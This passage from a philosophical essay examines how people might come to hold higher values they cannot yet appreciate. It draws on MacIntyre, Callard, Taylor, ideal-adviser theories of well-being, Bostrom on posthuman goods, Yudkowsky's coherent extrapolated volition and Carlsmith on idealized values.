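Suppose that changing is worth 3 by a woman's present standards and 9 by the standards she would have later, while staying as she is would be worth 5 by her present standards and 2 by the later ones. Let w be the weight she gives to the later standards, and 1 − w the weight she gives to her present ones. Then:

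Value of changing = 3(1 − w) + 9w = 3 + 6w

Value of staying = 5(1 − w) + 2w = 5 − 3w

Changing is better when 3 + 6w is greater than 5 − 3w, which means when w is more than 2/9, or about 22%.

| Weight of later standards | Value of changing | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 5 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| 22.2% | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| 50% | 6 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 9 | 2 |

So she should change even if she gives her present standards three times as much weight as the later ones. This assumes, among other things, that a point is worth the same to both selves. If the later self's points were worth half as much, her 9 and 2 would become 4.5 and 1, and she should change only if the later standards had a weight of more than 4/11, or about 36%.

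Another assumption is that the later standards should count even if nobody ever has them. If the woman stays as she is, no later self will rate her life at 2, and she may go on rating it at 5. If only selves who will exist count, staying is worth 5 whatever w is, and changing is better only when w is more than 1/3. But she may not keep her present standards even if she chooses to stay as she is. Rushton points out that someone who decides in their early twenties never to risk such a change will still be a different person in middle age.

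It is also hard to say who should set the weight. If the woman uses her present standards, she will probably give the later ones very little weight, and her later self would do the reverse. A neutral rule might give every year of life the same weight. If she is 30 and expects to live another 50 years after changing, the later standards get 50/80, or 62.5%, and she should change. If she expects to live only five more years, they get 5/35, or about 14%, and she shouldn't. But this rule favors anyone who recruits the young, because young recruits have more years left to live by the new standards.

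Fanatics pose a worse problem. Suppose a cult would make her so devoted that she would rate her new life at 100 instead of 9. She would then have to give her later standards a weight of only 2% to choose to join. The more thoroughly the cult would change her, the less weight those standards would need.

Pettigrew discusses a similar worry about nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people towards one option. On one test, a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged approve of it. Paul and Cass Sunstein objected in 2019 that people may approve only because the choice changed their values. Pettigrew accepts the objection and proposes a new test based on his weighted selves. But the cult would pass this test too unless the weights depended on which standards were better, and a woman who knew which were better could follow them without the test.

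### The child who plays chess for sweets

The woman in these examples chooses all at once between two finished selves. People more often come to value things gradually, without making such a choice. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre describes how this can begin. An adult wants to teach chess to a clever seven-year-old who loves sweets but isn't interested in the game. The adult promises the child some sweets for playing once a week and more for winning. The adult then plays just well enough to make winning difficult.

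At first the child has every reason to cheat. But as *MacIntyre* (2010) summarises the story, the child may come to enjoy the unusual combination of skills that chess requires, and want to play well for its own sake. MacIntyre says that a child who cheats at that point defeats himself or herself, not the adult.

MacIntyre uses the child to distinguish two kinds of good. External goods are connected to an activity only by circumstance. Children can get sweets without playing chess, and adults can get money, status and power in many ways. People can get internal goods only by taking part in that activity, or one very like it, and following its standards. *Missing the point?* (2026) gives as examples the strategic imagination that chess players develop, excellent portraits, and the good of living as a painter.

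This explains how someone can start pursuing a good they can't yet see. The sweets are a bribe, like the figs that Maimonides' teacher promised, meant to keep the child at the board long enough to notice something better. The selfish man's brother could do the same by promising to leave him money if he visits every week. The change would also show in the man's behaviour, because he would keep visiting after he learned that the money was gone.

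But the story doesn't show that chess is better than sweets. A gambler may start playing cards for money and end up playing for the thrill, even while he loses his house. MacIntyre could reply that an internal good requires an activity with standards of excellence, which playing a slot machine lacks. Swindling has such standards, though, and it would be better not to discover its internal goods. A young man who takes it up for the money may come to love the patience, acting and knowledge of people it requires, and refuse an easy theft as beneath him.

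### Aspiration

Unlike the child, who doesn't set out to love chess and for whom the adult arranges everything, some people set out to value something they don't yet value. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, calls this aspiration and discusses how people manage it in the podcast interview *Agnes Callard on the Theory of Everything* (2018).

Her main example is a student who takes a class because she wants to appreciate classical music. The student's reason is hard to state. It can't be the value she will find in music by the end of the class, because she doesn't find it there yet. An easy grade or a wish to impress somebody may be part of it, but can't be all of it, because then she would have no complaint about a teacher who gave everyone full marks and let them sleep. A general wish to learn something good isn't enough either, because a class on wine would satisfy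 it equally well.

Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that the student needs a different kind of reason, a proleptic one. Someone with a proleptic reason acts for the sake of a value she doesn't yet fully grasp, knows that her grasp is defective, and wants to improve it. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's 2018 book, quotes Callard's description of this grasp as "inchoate, anticipatory and indirect".

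The student may have to rely on a motive she already has. She might promise herself chocolate if she stays awake through a symphony. MacIntyre's child also works for sweets, but would be happy to get them for nothing. If the student falls asleep and eats the chocolate anyway, she will feel that she has failed, because she uses the chocolate to make up for something she already thinks she lacks.

Callard's account offers a way around Paul's argument. Thomason explains that, for Callard, the moment when someone decides to "go for it" is only one part of a longer transformation. The music student doesn't need to know at the start what a lifetime of music is worth. She can listen to one quartet, and what she notices in it gives her a slightly better reason to listen to the next.

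Having a child is less like this, because nobody can try a small part of it first. Friendship is more like the music class, because the selfish man can start with a single visit to his brother.

*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard, 2017) distinguishes aspiration from two other kinds of change. People who cultivate themselves acquire skills or habits that serve values they already have, as an ambitious lawyer might learn to speak in public. Other people acquire new values because something happens to them, whereas an aspirant acquires them through her own work. Callard concludes that the aspirant's reasons, which she calls proleptic, are not internal, meaning that nobody could derive them just by reasoning well about how to satisfy the aspirant's present desires.

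Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds it strange that Callard's aspirants have an intellectual respect for what they pursue but no actual desire to do it. Most people who take a music class already like some music. Perhaps the student once heard a cello and wants to hear more. Her reason would then be ordinary, like that of the selfish man who starts from his fondness for a dog.

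That seems right about how most people begin, but wanting more of what she already likes doesn't explain everything the student does. If the teacher says that her favourite piece is sentimental and that one she finds dull is better, a person who only wanted more enjoyment would ignore him. The student listens to the dull piece again because she suspects the fault is in how she listens. Callard's account is strongest when it explains why this can be reasonable.

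### Whether indoctrination feels any different

A learner can also reasonably suspect the teacher. The Point reports that the philosopher Kate Manne criticised Callard for championing aspiration without accounting for harmful things that are also called aspiration.

Imagine a second student, who joins a sect because its members seem unusually calm. She finds the chanting tedious but believes she doesn't yet understand it. She rewards herself with chocolate for staying awake. When she doubts the leader, he tells her that her doubts show how far she has to go, and she tries harder. After two years she loves the chanting and is grateful to the people who helped her.

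Everything Callard says about the music student is also true of a woman who joins a sect. She acts for a value she doesn't fully grasp, she knows that her grasp is defective, and she has worked hard to change. She can't tell her case from the student's by looking inward, because if the sect has indoctrinated her well, its teaching feels like insight. Her sense that her grasp is defective doesn't help either, since the leader encouraged it for his own purposes.

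So proleptic reasons can explain why it was rational to *try* to appreciate something, but they don't show whether it was worth appreciating. Callard may not have intended them to. But a learner who wants to know whether the new value is higher needs further evidence.

One might hope to distinguish teaching from indoctrination by how the teacher teaches, but Lang (2007), in *The Great Indoctrination Re-construction Project*, says that both teachers and students still struggle to tell where one ends and the other begins. *Liberal indoctrination and the problem of community* (1997) argues that exposing students to criticism and alternatives, which is commonly considered good education, also indoctrinates them into a particular style of forming beliefs. The essay supports teaching this way but argues that no analysis of the word "indoctrination" can rid it of every trace of indoctrination.

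However, education can be better than a sect without being perfectly pure. A music student can hear other teachers, talk to people who dropped the class, and leave without losing her family. In time she may also catch her own teacher in a mistake and convince him of it. In a sect, every disagreement with the leader counts against the follower. Outsiders can see these differences, and so can the learner if she looks for them before she starts.

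A teacher's openness and honesty don't settle which value is higher. Such a teacher can be wrong about music, and a parent who allows no argument may teach a child that cruelty is bad.

### Changes that remove an error

In *Explanation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Charles Taylor suggests a test that doesn't depend on the teacher, which is to ask whether the change in the learner removed an error. It isn't enough that the learner ends up wanting the new thing, or can't help wanting it. Someone may be hopelessly addicted to smoking, and this doesn't show that he ought to smoke.

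His simplest example is a man who walks into a classroom and seems to see a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes, looks carefully and sees it again. He now believes the elephant is there, although it is as unlikely as ever, because he knows that looking carefully helps get rid of mistakes.

Taylor thinks that people can improve their understanding of their own feelings in the same way. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and vaguely assumes that nobody can love and resent the same person. When he realises that people can, he sees that he does love her. He trusts his new opinion because he reached it by clearing up a confusion, and he doesn't need to compare it with some independent measure of love.

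The last of these examples is a change in values. Pete screams at his parents, bullies his younger siblings, and feels cheated. Eventually he realises that he has been assuming that the eldest child deserves more than the others. Once he puts this into words, he no longer believes it, and he starts to treat his family better. Taylor says that Pete can be confident that he has grown, because he could hold his old view only while he didn't notice what it was.

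The conclusion of this kind of argument is only that Pete's new view is better than his old one, and some third view may be better still. This suits someone who is trying to learn about a higher value, because he can move to a better view without knowing which view is best.

It also works fairly well for standards. Taylor discusses communities in which a family's honour may oblige a man to kill a female relative. An outsider who denies that honour matters won't persuade him. But if the man notices that other peoples define honour differently, and that his own idea of it has to fit with his other beliefs, such as those about what God commands, he can begin to ask what true honour is. The man who believes in blood feuds might discover in this way, without anyone giving him a new first principle, that he has been confusing being honourable with being feared.

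Taylor explains the decline of gruesome public executions similarly. People in the eighteenth century already thought that pain was bad. But they also thought that a punishment had to restore an order in the universe that the crime had disturbed, so a terrible crime called for a great deal of pain. When they stopped believing in that order, they lost much of their reason for inflicting pain, and so they came to rank avoiding suffering higher.

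The test is weak because somebody has to decide what counts as an error. Pete's parents were the first to tell the social worker that he felt cheated of his rights, and they had an interest in a quieter house. Even if they really had given him all the chores and his brother all the presents, they might have persuaded him that his resentment rested on a silly belief about eldest children. He would have felt the same relief and been just as sure that he had grown. A sect leader does this deliberately. He tells a new member that she used to mistake dependence for love, and once she agrees, leaving her family feels like correcting an error.

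Taylor would say that Pete's version is true and the sect's isn't. But we can't tell this from the change itself, only by finding out how Pete's parents treated him and whether the woman's family loved her. People also convert in opposite directions. Someone who loses a religious faith and someone who gains one may both say that they have stopped deceiving themselves, and at least one of them is wrong.

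Correcting an error doesn't guarantee better values either. The man who believes in blood feuds may realise that nothing terrible happens to a family that ignores an insult, and conclude that he owes his family nothing. Taylor himself allows that people may lose something valuable when they give up a narrower way of life, and that some differences between cultures may be too great for any argument to settle.

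The test is least useful for the music student. She was never confused about music, but she had missed something in it, and Taylor's account counts noticing a relevant factor as removing an error. After a year she can hear the second violin answer the first, and the score proves that she isn't imagining it. But a smoker can learn to tell forty kinds of tobacco apart, and a blindfold test would prove that he isn't imagining the differences. To show that her discovery is worth more than his, she would have to explain why what she hears matters. Pointing out that she used to miss it wouldn't show this, because the smoker could say the same about the differences between tobaccos.

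## Whether an improved version of oneself can judge in one's place

Someone who doubts both his own judgment and his teachers' might wish for an adviser who knew him completely, understood every life open to him and never reasoned badly. Several philosophers have defined a person's good as whatever such an adviser, imagined as a fully informed and fully rational version of that person, would want the actual person to want. Rosati (1995) calls these "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

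### Lonnie and Lonnie-Plus

Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse.

Railton imagines giving Lonnie unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. This improved Lonnie, whom he calls Lonnie-Plus, can see that clear liquids would soon help, and also how distasteful Lonnie would find them. If Lonnie-Plus had to take Lonnie's place, he would want to want clear liquids, so Railton concludes that they are good for Lonnie.

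Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because the two have different needs. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for more information, but he might well want Lonnie to have more.

This seems to solve the selfish man's problem. Suppose an improved version of him knew exactly what friendship was like, and would want to want it if he were in the man's place. Then friendship is good for the man, even if he can't imagine it or say why. Similarly, water is good for Lonnie whether or not he understands dehydration. On this account, something far beyond a person's understanding can be good for him, provided it is related to him in the right way.

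The account covers only one of the three senses of "higher", a better kind of good for the same person. Railton accepts that some people may be made so that unappetizing things are good for them. He would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than deny that satisfying it could ever benefit anyone. The improved version of a man who believes in blood feuds might therefore advise revenge, but that wouldn't show that revenge was the better justified standard.

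The selfish man also can't consult his adviser. Railton answers that people who act on wants that match their interests usually feel better for it. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids, drinks some and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Feeling better is useful evidence about thirst but weaker evidence about friendship, because a man may have to keep up a friendship for years before he feels much better for it.

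### Why desires need improving

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks that our desires make things good should want to improve those desires first. We charge a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, we wouldn't have that reason to charge it. Enoch concludes that consulting an improved version of oneself makes sense only as a way to detect what is good independently of our desires.

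Sobel (2009) replies in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that a desire based on a mistake isn't fully a desire for the thing itself. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing they are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have with him. Similarly, if the selfish man turns down friendship because he pictures an endless exchange of favours, he is turning down something other than friendship.

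Sobel compares consulting the adviser to running a careful test of which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers make sure that the taster's palate is clean and vary the order of the flavours so that the taster knows what each one is really like. They needn't have any view about which flavour the taster ought to prefer.

This answers Enoch well, but it makes the theory depend on the adviser having what Sobel, following Henry Sidgwick, calls a "perfect forecast" of each option. Sobel had argued in 1994 that it is hard to see how anyone could have one.

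### Whether one adviser could know every life

*Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's 1994 argument, sorts the ways an adviser might learn about the lives open to a person. There are roughly three:

1. It could learn about a life without living it. But Sobel thinks that some lives contain experiences that nobody can know about from a description, as Mary couldn't know what red looks like.
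2. It could live the lives one after another. But each life would change how it experienced the next. Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who has already had many can't find out what another would be like for somebody who has never kissed anyone.
3. It could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.

According to an online essay co-written by crazy88, Sobel rejects the third method for two reasons. When the memories come back, the adviser has a single point of view, formed by all of its lives together, and suddenly remembering a life from that point of view may be very different from living it. The adviser might also go mad.

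Suppose the selfish man's adviser remembers fifty years of contented solitude and fifty years of close friendship. Thinking of the solitude now makes it miss its friends, though it missed no one at the time. It may conclude that solitude is miserable, when it has only learned that solitude is miserable for people who have had friends.

Rosati raises a related difficulty about character. In his review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains that choosing between licorice and peach ice cream doesn't change what a person likes. But choosing between caring how other people feel and staying stubbornly insensitive to them also means deciding whether to develop or stifle one's capacity for sympathy. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change character so completely that it might have no settled personality left on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such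 an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible.

Defenders have replied in several ways. According to *Against utilitarianism*, Anton Tupa argues that an adviser could assess a life without taking up its point of view, and he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. This fits the fact that people can judge kidney stones worse than a sore throat without having had kidney stones. Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time. He thinks the resulting ranking could be accurate without being perfectly precise, which is all we expect when we compare flavours of ice cream.

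These replies are enough for many ordinary choices. To advise the selfish man, the adviser needs to know whether friendship would be better for him than flattery, but not what every possible first kiss is like. Small errors about friendship or flattery probably won't change the answer.

One could also require the adviser to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an adviser who knows *everything* about a person's options, not to one who knows everything the person could know. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* likewise separates theories based on informed preferences from those based on ideal ones, and gives a qualified defence of the informed kind. But an adviser who knows only what the person could know is less useful for judging the highest goods. Such an adviser can still recommend friendship, but can't say anything about a good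 that requires a sense the person could never have.

### Whether the order of learning matters

Railton hopes we can work out what an adviser would want by changing a person's beliefs a few at a time. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would stop wanting to act on his craving. If he then learned something else, his desires would change again, and after enough of these steps we might know what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton says this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, which he admits is a big "if".

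A person can learn ten things in 3,628,800 different orders. If the selfish man first spends a happy year with a friend and then learns how much it hurts to lose one, he may decide that friendship is worth the pain. If he learns about the pain first, he may hold back during the year with his friend, find it dull, and decide that he was right to be wary, even though he has learned about the same two things.

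Railton also recognises that giving a person so much information may change the desires it was meant to reveal. He replies that even asking people what they prefer can change their preferences, and that this is a reason for caution but not for abandoning the idea that people have interests.

Sobel's "too many voices" objection is that people's outlooks change as they age, so the improved version of a man at 20 may disagree with the improved version of him at 60. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

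Crazy88 and their co-author, inspired by Bostrom, suggest putting the different versions of a person into a parliament, where they vote and make deals with each other. Each version has developed from a different time in the person's life or along a different path. No version has to live every life, so none needs to forget anything.

Voting doesn't always produce a winner, however. Suppose three improved versions of the selfish man rank three lives as follows:

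| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From age 20 | Friendship | Solitude | Fame |
| From age 40 | Solitude | Fame | Friendship |
| From age 60 | Fame | Friendship | Solitude |

Two of the three versions prefer friendship to solitude, two prefer solitude to fame, and two prefer fame to friendship. Whichever life they choose, a majority would rather have another. Deals might break the deadlock, for example if the oldest version cares little about fame and gives way. But the result would depend on the rules for making deals, which somebody has to choose.

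Someone also has to choose the parliament's members. If most of the lives a man could lead would drive him mad, a parliament picked at random would consist mostly of madmen. And if Sobel is right that some lives can be judged only from experience, no member can compare its own life with all the others. The co-authors admit these problems but think they matter less if the parliament is used only to estimate what is good for someone, not to define it.

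### Whether the adviser would pity or despise us

Sobel also worries that the adviser might think the actual person better off dead. Being used to a much better condition, it might see an ordinary human life as we would see our own life after severe brain damage. It would be judging how far the person fell short of that condition rather than how well the person's life was going.

The adviser's contempt needn't make all of its advice wrong. Suppose a life with friendship is really worth 6 to the selfish man, a life with flattery is worth 3, and death is worth 0. If contempt makes the adviser take 10 points off every human life, it will rate the life with friendship at −4 and the one with flattery at −7. It still ranks friendship above flattery, so the man could trust that part of its advice, but it wrongly ranks death above both.

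An adviser's contempt might not lower its opinion of every life equally. An adviser who had come to love higher mathematics might see little difference between friendship and flattery, as some adults see little difference between two games that matter a great deal to children. The usual remedy is to ask the adviser what it would want if it were in the person's place. This helps only if the adviser can set aside its present feelings, which Railton concedes may be psychologically impossible.

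*Against utilitarianism* dismisses the worries about contempt and madness as obvious anthropomorphism, because they assume that an ideal mind would have human weaknesses. That objection may be fair if the adviser is nothing like us, but the adviser is supposed to be an improved version of this particular man. The fewer of his weaknesses it has, the less clear it is that its wishes have anything to do with him.

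### Whether the person has any reason to listen

Rosati argues that what is good for someone must connect with what they care about, and that the wishes of an improved self who advises them might not. Someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. Norlin describes Rosati's example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must empathize with her friends to understand how much this hurts them. But if she lacks that empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants.

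Sobel thinks advice based on better information is rarely so alien. People ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be odd to reject the advice because they don't yet have the desires they might form afterwards. If a man would like butter pecan ice cream once he tasted it, it suits him, even if he doesn't want any now.

The comparison with ice cream works if the selfish man would come to like friendship without acquiring any new capacity. If he would first have to acquire a capacity for sympathy, his case is closer to Rosati's. Sobel's reply is therefore better for a man who already has some sympathy, such as fondness for his dog, than for one who has never cared about anyone.

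In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds to Rosati's further point that people may have ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu counts those ideals among their motives. A selfish man who is slightly ashamed of himself would then already have some motive to side with the adviser.

Sarch (2010) rejects Rosati's starting point, at least for things that are good in themselves. Sarch examines five arguments for the view that such a thing can be good for someone only if they can care about it, and finds that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, friendship might benefit a man who could never care about it, though it is hard to picture such a friendship.

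Railton takes a middle position. He expects that people who became vividly convinced that they wouldn't want something on full reflection would normally feel less inclined to pursue it. But he says that reason may not require this change, and that the desire can survive the conviction, as it does in many smokers. So an adviser could be right about what is good for the selfish man and still fail to motivate him.

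Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an adviser can't reasonably want a man to want something if it would be irrational for him to want it. That depends on how he could acquire the desire, and therefore on what the adviser could reliably tell him. If the adviser knows that a good is wonderful but can't say anything that would give the man a reason to pursue it, the adviser can't reasonably want him to want it. If Shemmer is right, what the man can learn still limits what the adviser can recommend, though the theory seemed to remove that limit.

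### Goods that only greater minds can enjoy

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) discusses posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than present humans. He thinks we may be as unable to understand their concerns as chimpanzees are to understand our philosophies and ambitions. We can't picture a 200-dimensional sphere because we lack the brainpower, and we may be unable to picture posthuman life for the same reason.

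One might conclude that anyone who wants such a life has to give up human values. Bostrom disagrees, and he relies on a theory from David Lewis. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A thing is one of a person's values exactly when that person, knowing it perfectly and thinking as clearly as possible, would want to want it.
2. People can't now be perfectly acquainted with some posthuman goods, because they lack the necessary faculties.
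3. If people were perfectly acquainted with these goods, they might want to want them.
4. So these goods may already be values for us, although we can't appreciate them.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that some posthuman goods *may* be among our own values. If we were perfectly acquainted with them, we might equally want nothing to do with them. Bostrom infers that we should explore in small, careful steps to find out.

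Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), argues that members of one species may be right to value an experience or a way of life that has no value for members of another. Posthumans might therefore be right to treasure lives that we are right not to want. In Lewis's terms, the question is whether a being perfectly acquainted with posthuman goods would still be one of us. If it wouldn't, its wishes may be evidence of what is good for posthumans but not of what is good for people.

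Suppose that a chimpanzee would want to want philosophy if it were perfectly acquainted with philosophy. To become acquainted with it, the chimpanzee would need language, a far better memory and an interest in abstract questions. It seems strange to say that an ordinary chimpanzee already values philosophy because a creature so different from it would.

Bostrom anticipates part of this objection. He compares becoming posthuman to going to heaven, and notes that sceptics may doubt a purified soul is still the same person. But he thinks people can survive large improvements, especially if they keep their memories, activities and feelings, and only add new capacities. Education, for example, radically changes people's intellectual lives, yet we still consider them the same people.

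I think this answers Agar for the first few changes but not for a long series of them. A woman who gains an extra sense and keeps her friends, her memories and her sense of humour can say whether the new sense has made her life better. If a thousand such changes leave her with nothing she once cared about, her approval at the end is much weaker evidence that she was right to begin. Bostrom replies that we can also value things other than ourselves, so we might want posthumans to exist even if we could never become posthuman. That is a reason to admire the good things in their lives, but it doesn't make those things good for us.

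Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, finds fatal flaws in the claim that posthuman life would be more beneficial than human life. The paper mainly addresses Bostrom's defense of that claim.

### A machine that acts on improved wishes

In 2004 the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful machine should take its goals from an improved version of what humanity wants. He called this coherent extrapolated volition and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and "had grown up farther together". The machine would act on these wishes only where they converge.

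A comment below crazy88's essay explains how this might work for one person. Suppose a man reaches for a glass of bleach that he thinks is water. A machine that had only learned to predict him would hand him the glass. Yudkowsky's machine would separate what the man wants from what he believes, replace his false belief with its own true one, work out what he would then choose, and bring him water.

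Water is an easy case because it is obvious which part of the man's decision is a mistake. The selfish man pursues praise. Perhaps praise is what he ultimately wants, in which case a better-informed version of him would want better flatterers. Or perhaps he wants other people to care about him and wrongly believes that praise is as close as he can get, in which case the better-informed version would want friends. His behavior so far may fit both accounts. The comment concedes that an accurate model of how people decide would be very messy, and that getting coherent advice from it isn't trivial.

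Crazy88 and their co-author argue that Yudkowsky's proposal is less vulnerable than Railton's theory to objections like Sobel's. Railton is explaining what a person's good is, so his theory must give the right answer in every case, while Yudkowsky needs only a method that finds that good reliably enough. But a machine that acts for everyone must also be right about when people's improved wishes agree. If better information led the man who believes in blood feuds towards revenge and his cousin towards the courts, the machine would have no shared wish to act on.

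### Many ways to improve a person

In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the general view that something is valuable from a person's point of view if they would favour it after some sort of idealisation. He points out that this could take many forms. One could give the person all the relevant facts, a vivid imagination, or more intelligence, willpower or empathy. One could remove their biases or the desires they don't endorse, or make their values consistent. One could also let representatives of different perspectives argue, bargain and vote.

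These changes could easily lead to different results. More empathy would probably make the selfish man want friends. More consistency might make him give up his fondness for his dog, since the dog is the one thing he cares about that brings him no advantage. Removing the desires he doesn't endorse might also end that fondness, if he thinks it is silly. More willpower might make him better at being selfish.

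Carlsmith doubts that any fact settles which of these procedures is the right one. If friendship were better for some independent reason, we could choose the procedure that recognises this, but then the procedure wouldn't be what made friendship good. The man could instead choose the procedure himself. Carlsmith objects that this gives people's opinions about procedures too much authority compared with their other opinions. It would also return the choice to the selfish man, who may not see why anyone would want more empathy.

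Sobel's ice cream test partly answers the question. If the purpose of improving people is to show them what their options are really like, then the procedure should give them more information and imagination, but not more willpower. It should give them more empathy only so far as that helps them understand what a life would be like. This rules out many procedures, but it leaves open the order in which the man should learn things and how to combine the verdicts of his different versions.

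Carlsmith also asks how far a person should trust the result. He imagines "galaxy Joe", an enormously enhanced version of himself, and supposes he could create either galaxy Joe's favourite world or a world of happy puppies playing in the grass. The puppies seem a fairly safe choice, because he can see their appeal. Galaxy Joe's world might be far better, or the enhancement might have gone wrong, and the present Carlsmith might be unable to tell which.

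The choice of procedure matters less when every sensible procedure would lead to the same advice. Lonnie-Plus would recommend water whether he had gained information, intelligence or empathy, and in any order. Many versions of the selfish man would probably recommend visiting his brother, even if they disagreed about how much of his life to devote to friends. We can't compare the advice this way for a good that needs an extra sense, because we don't know what any of the improved versions would experience.
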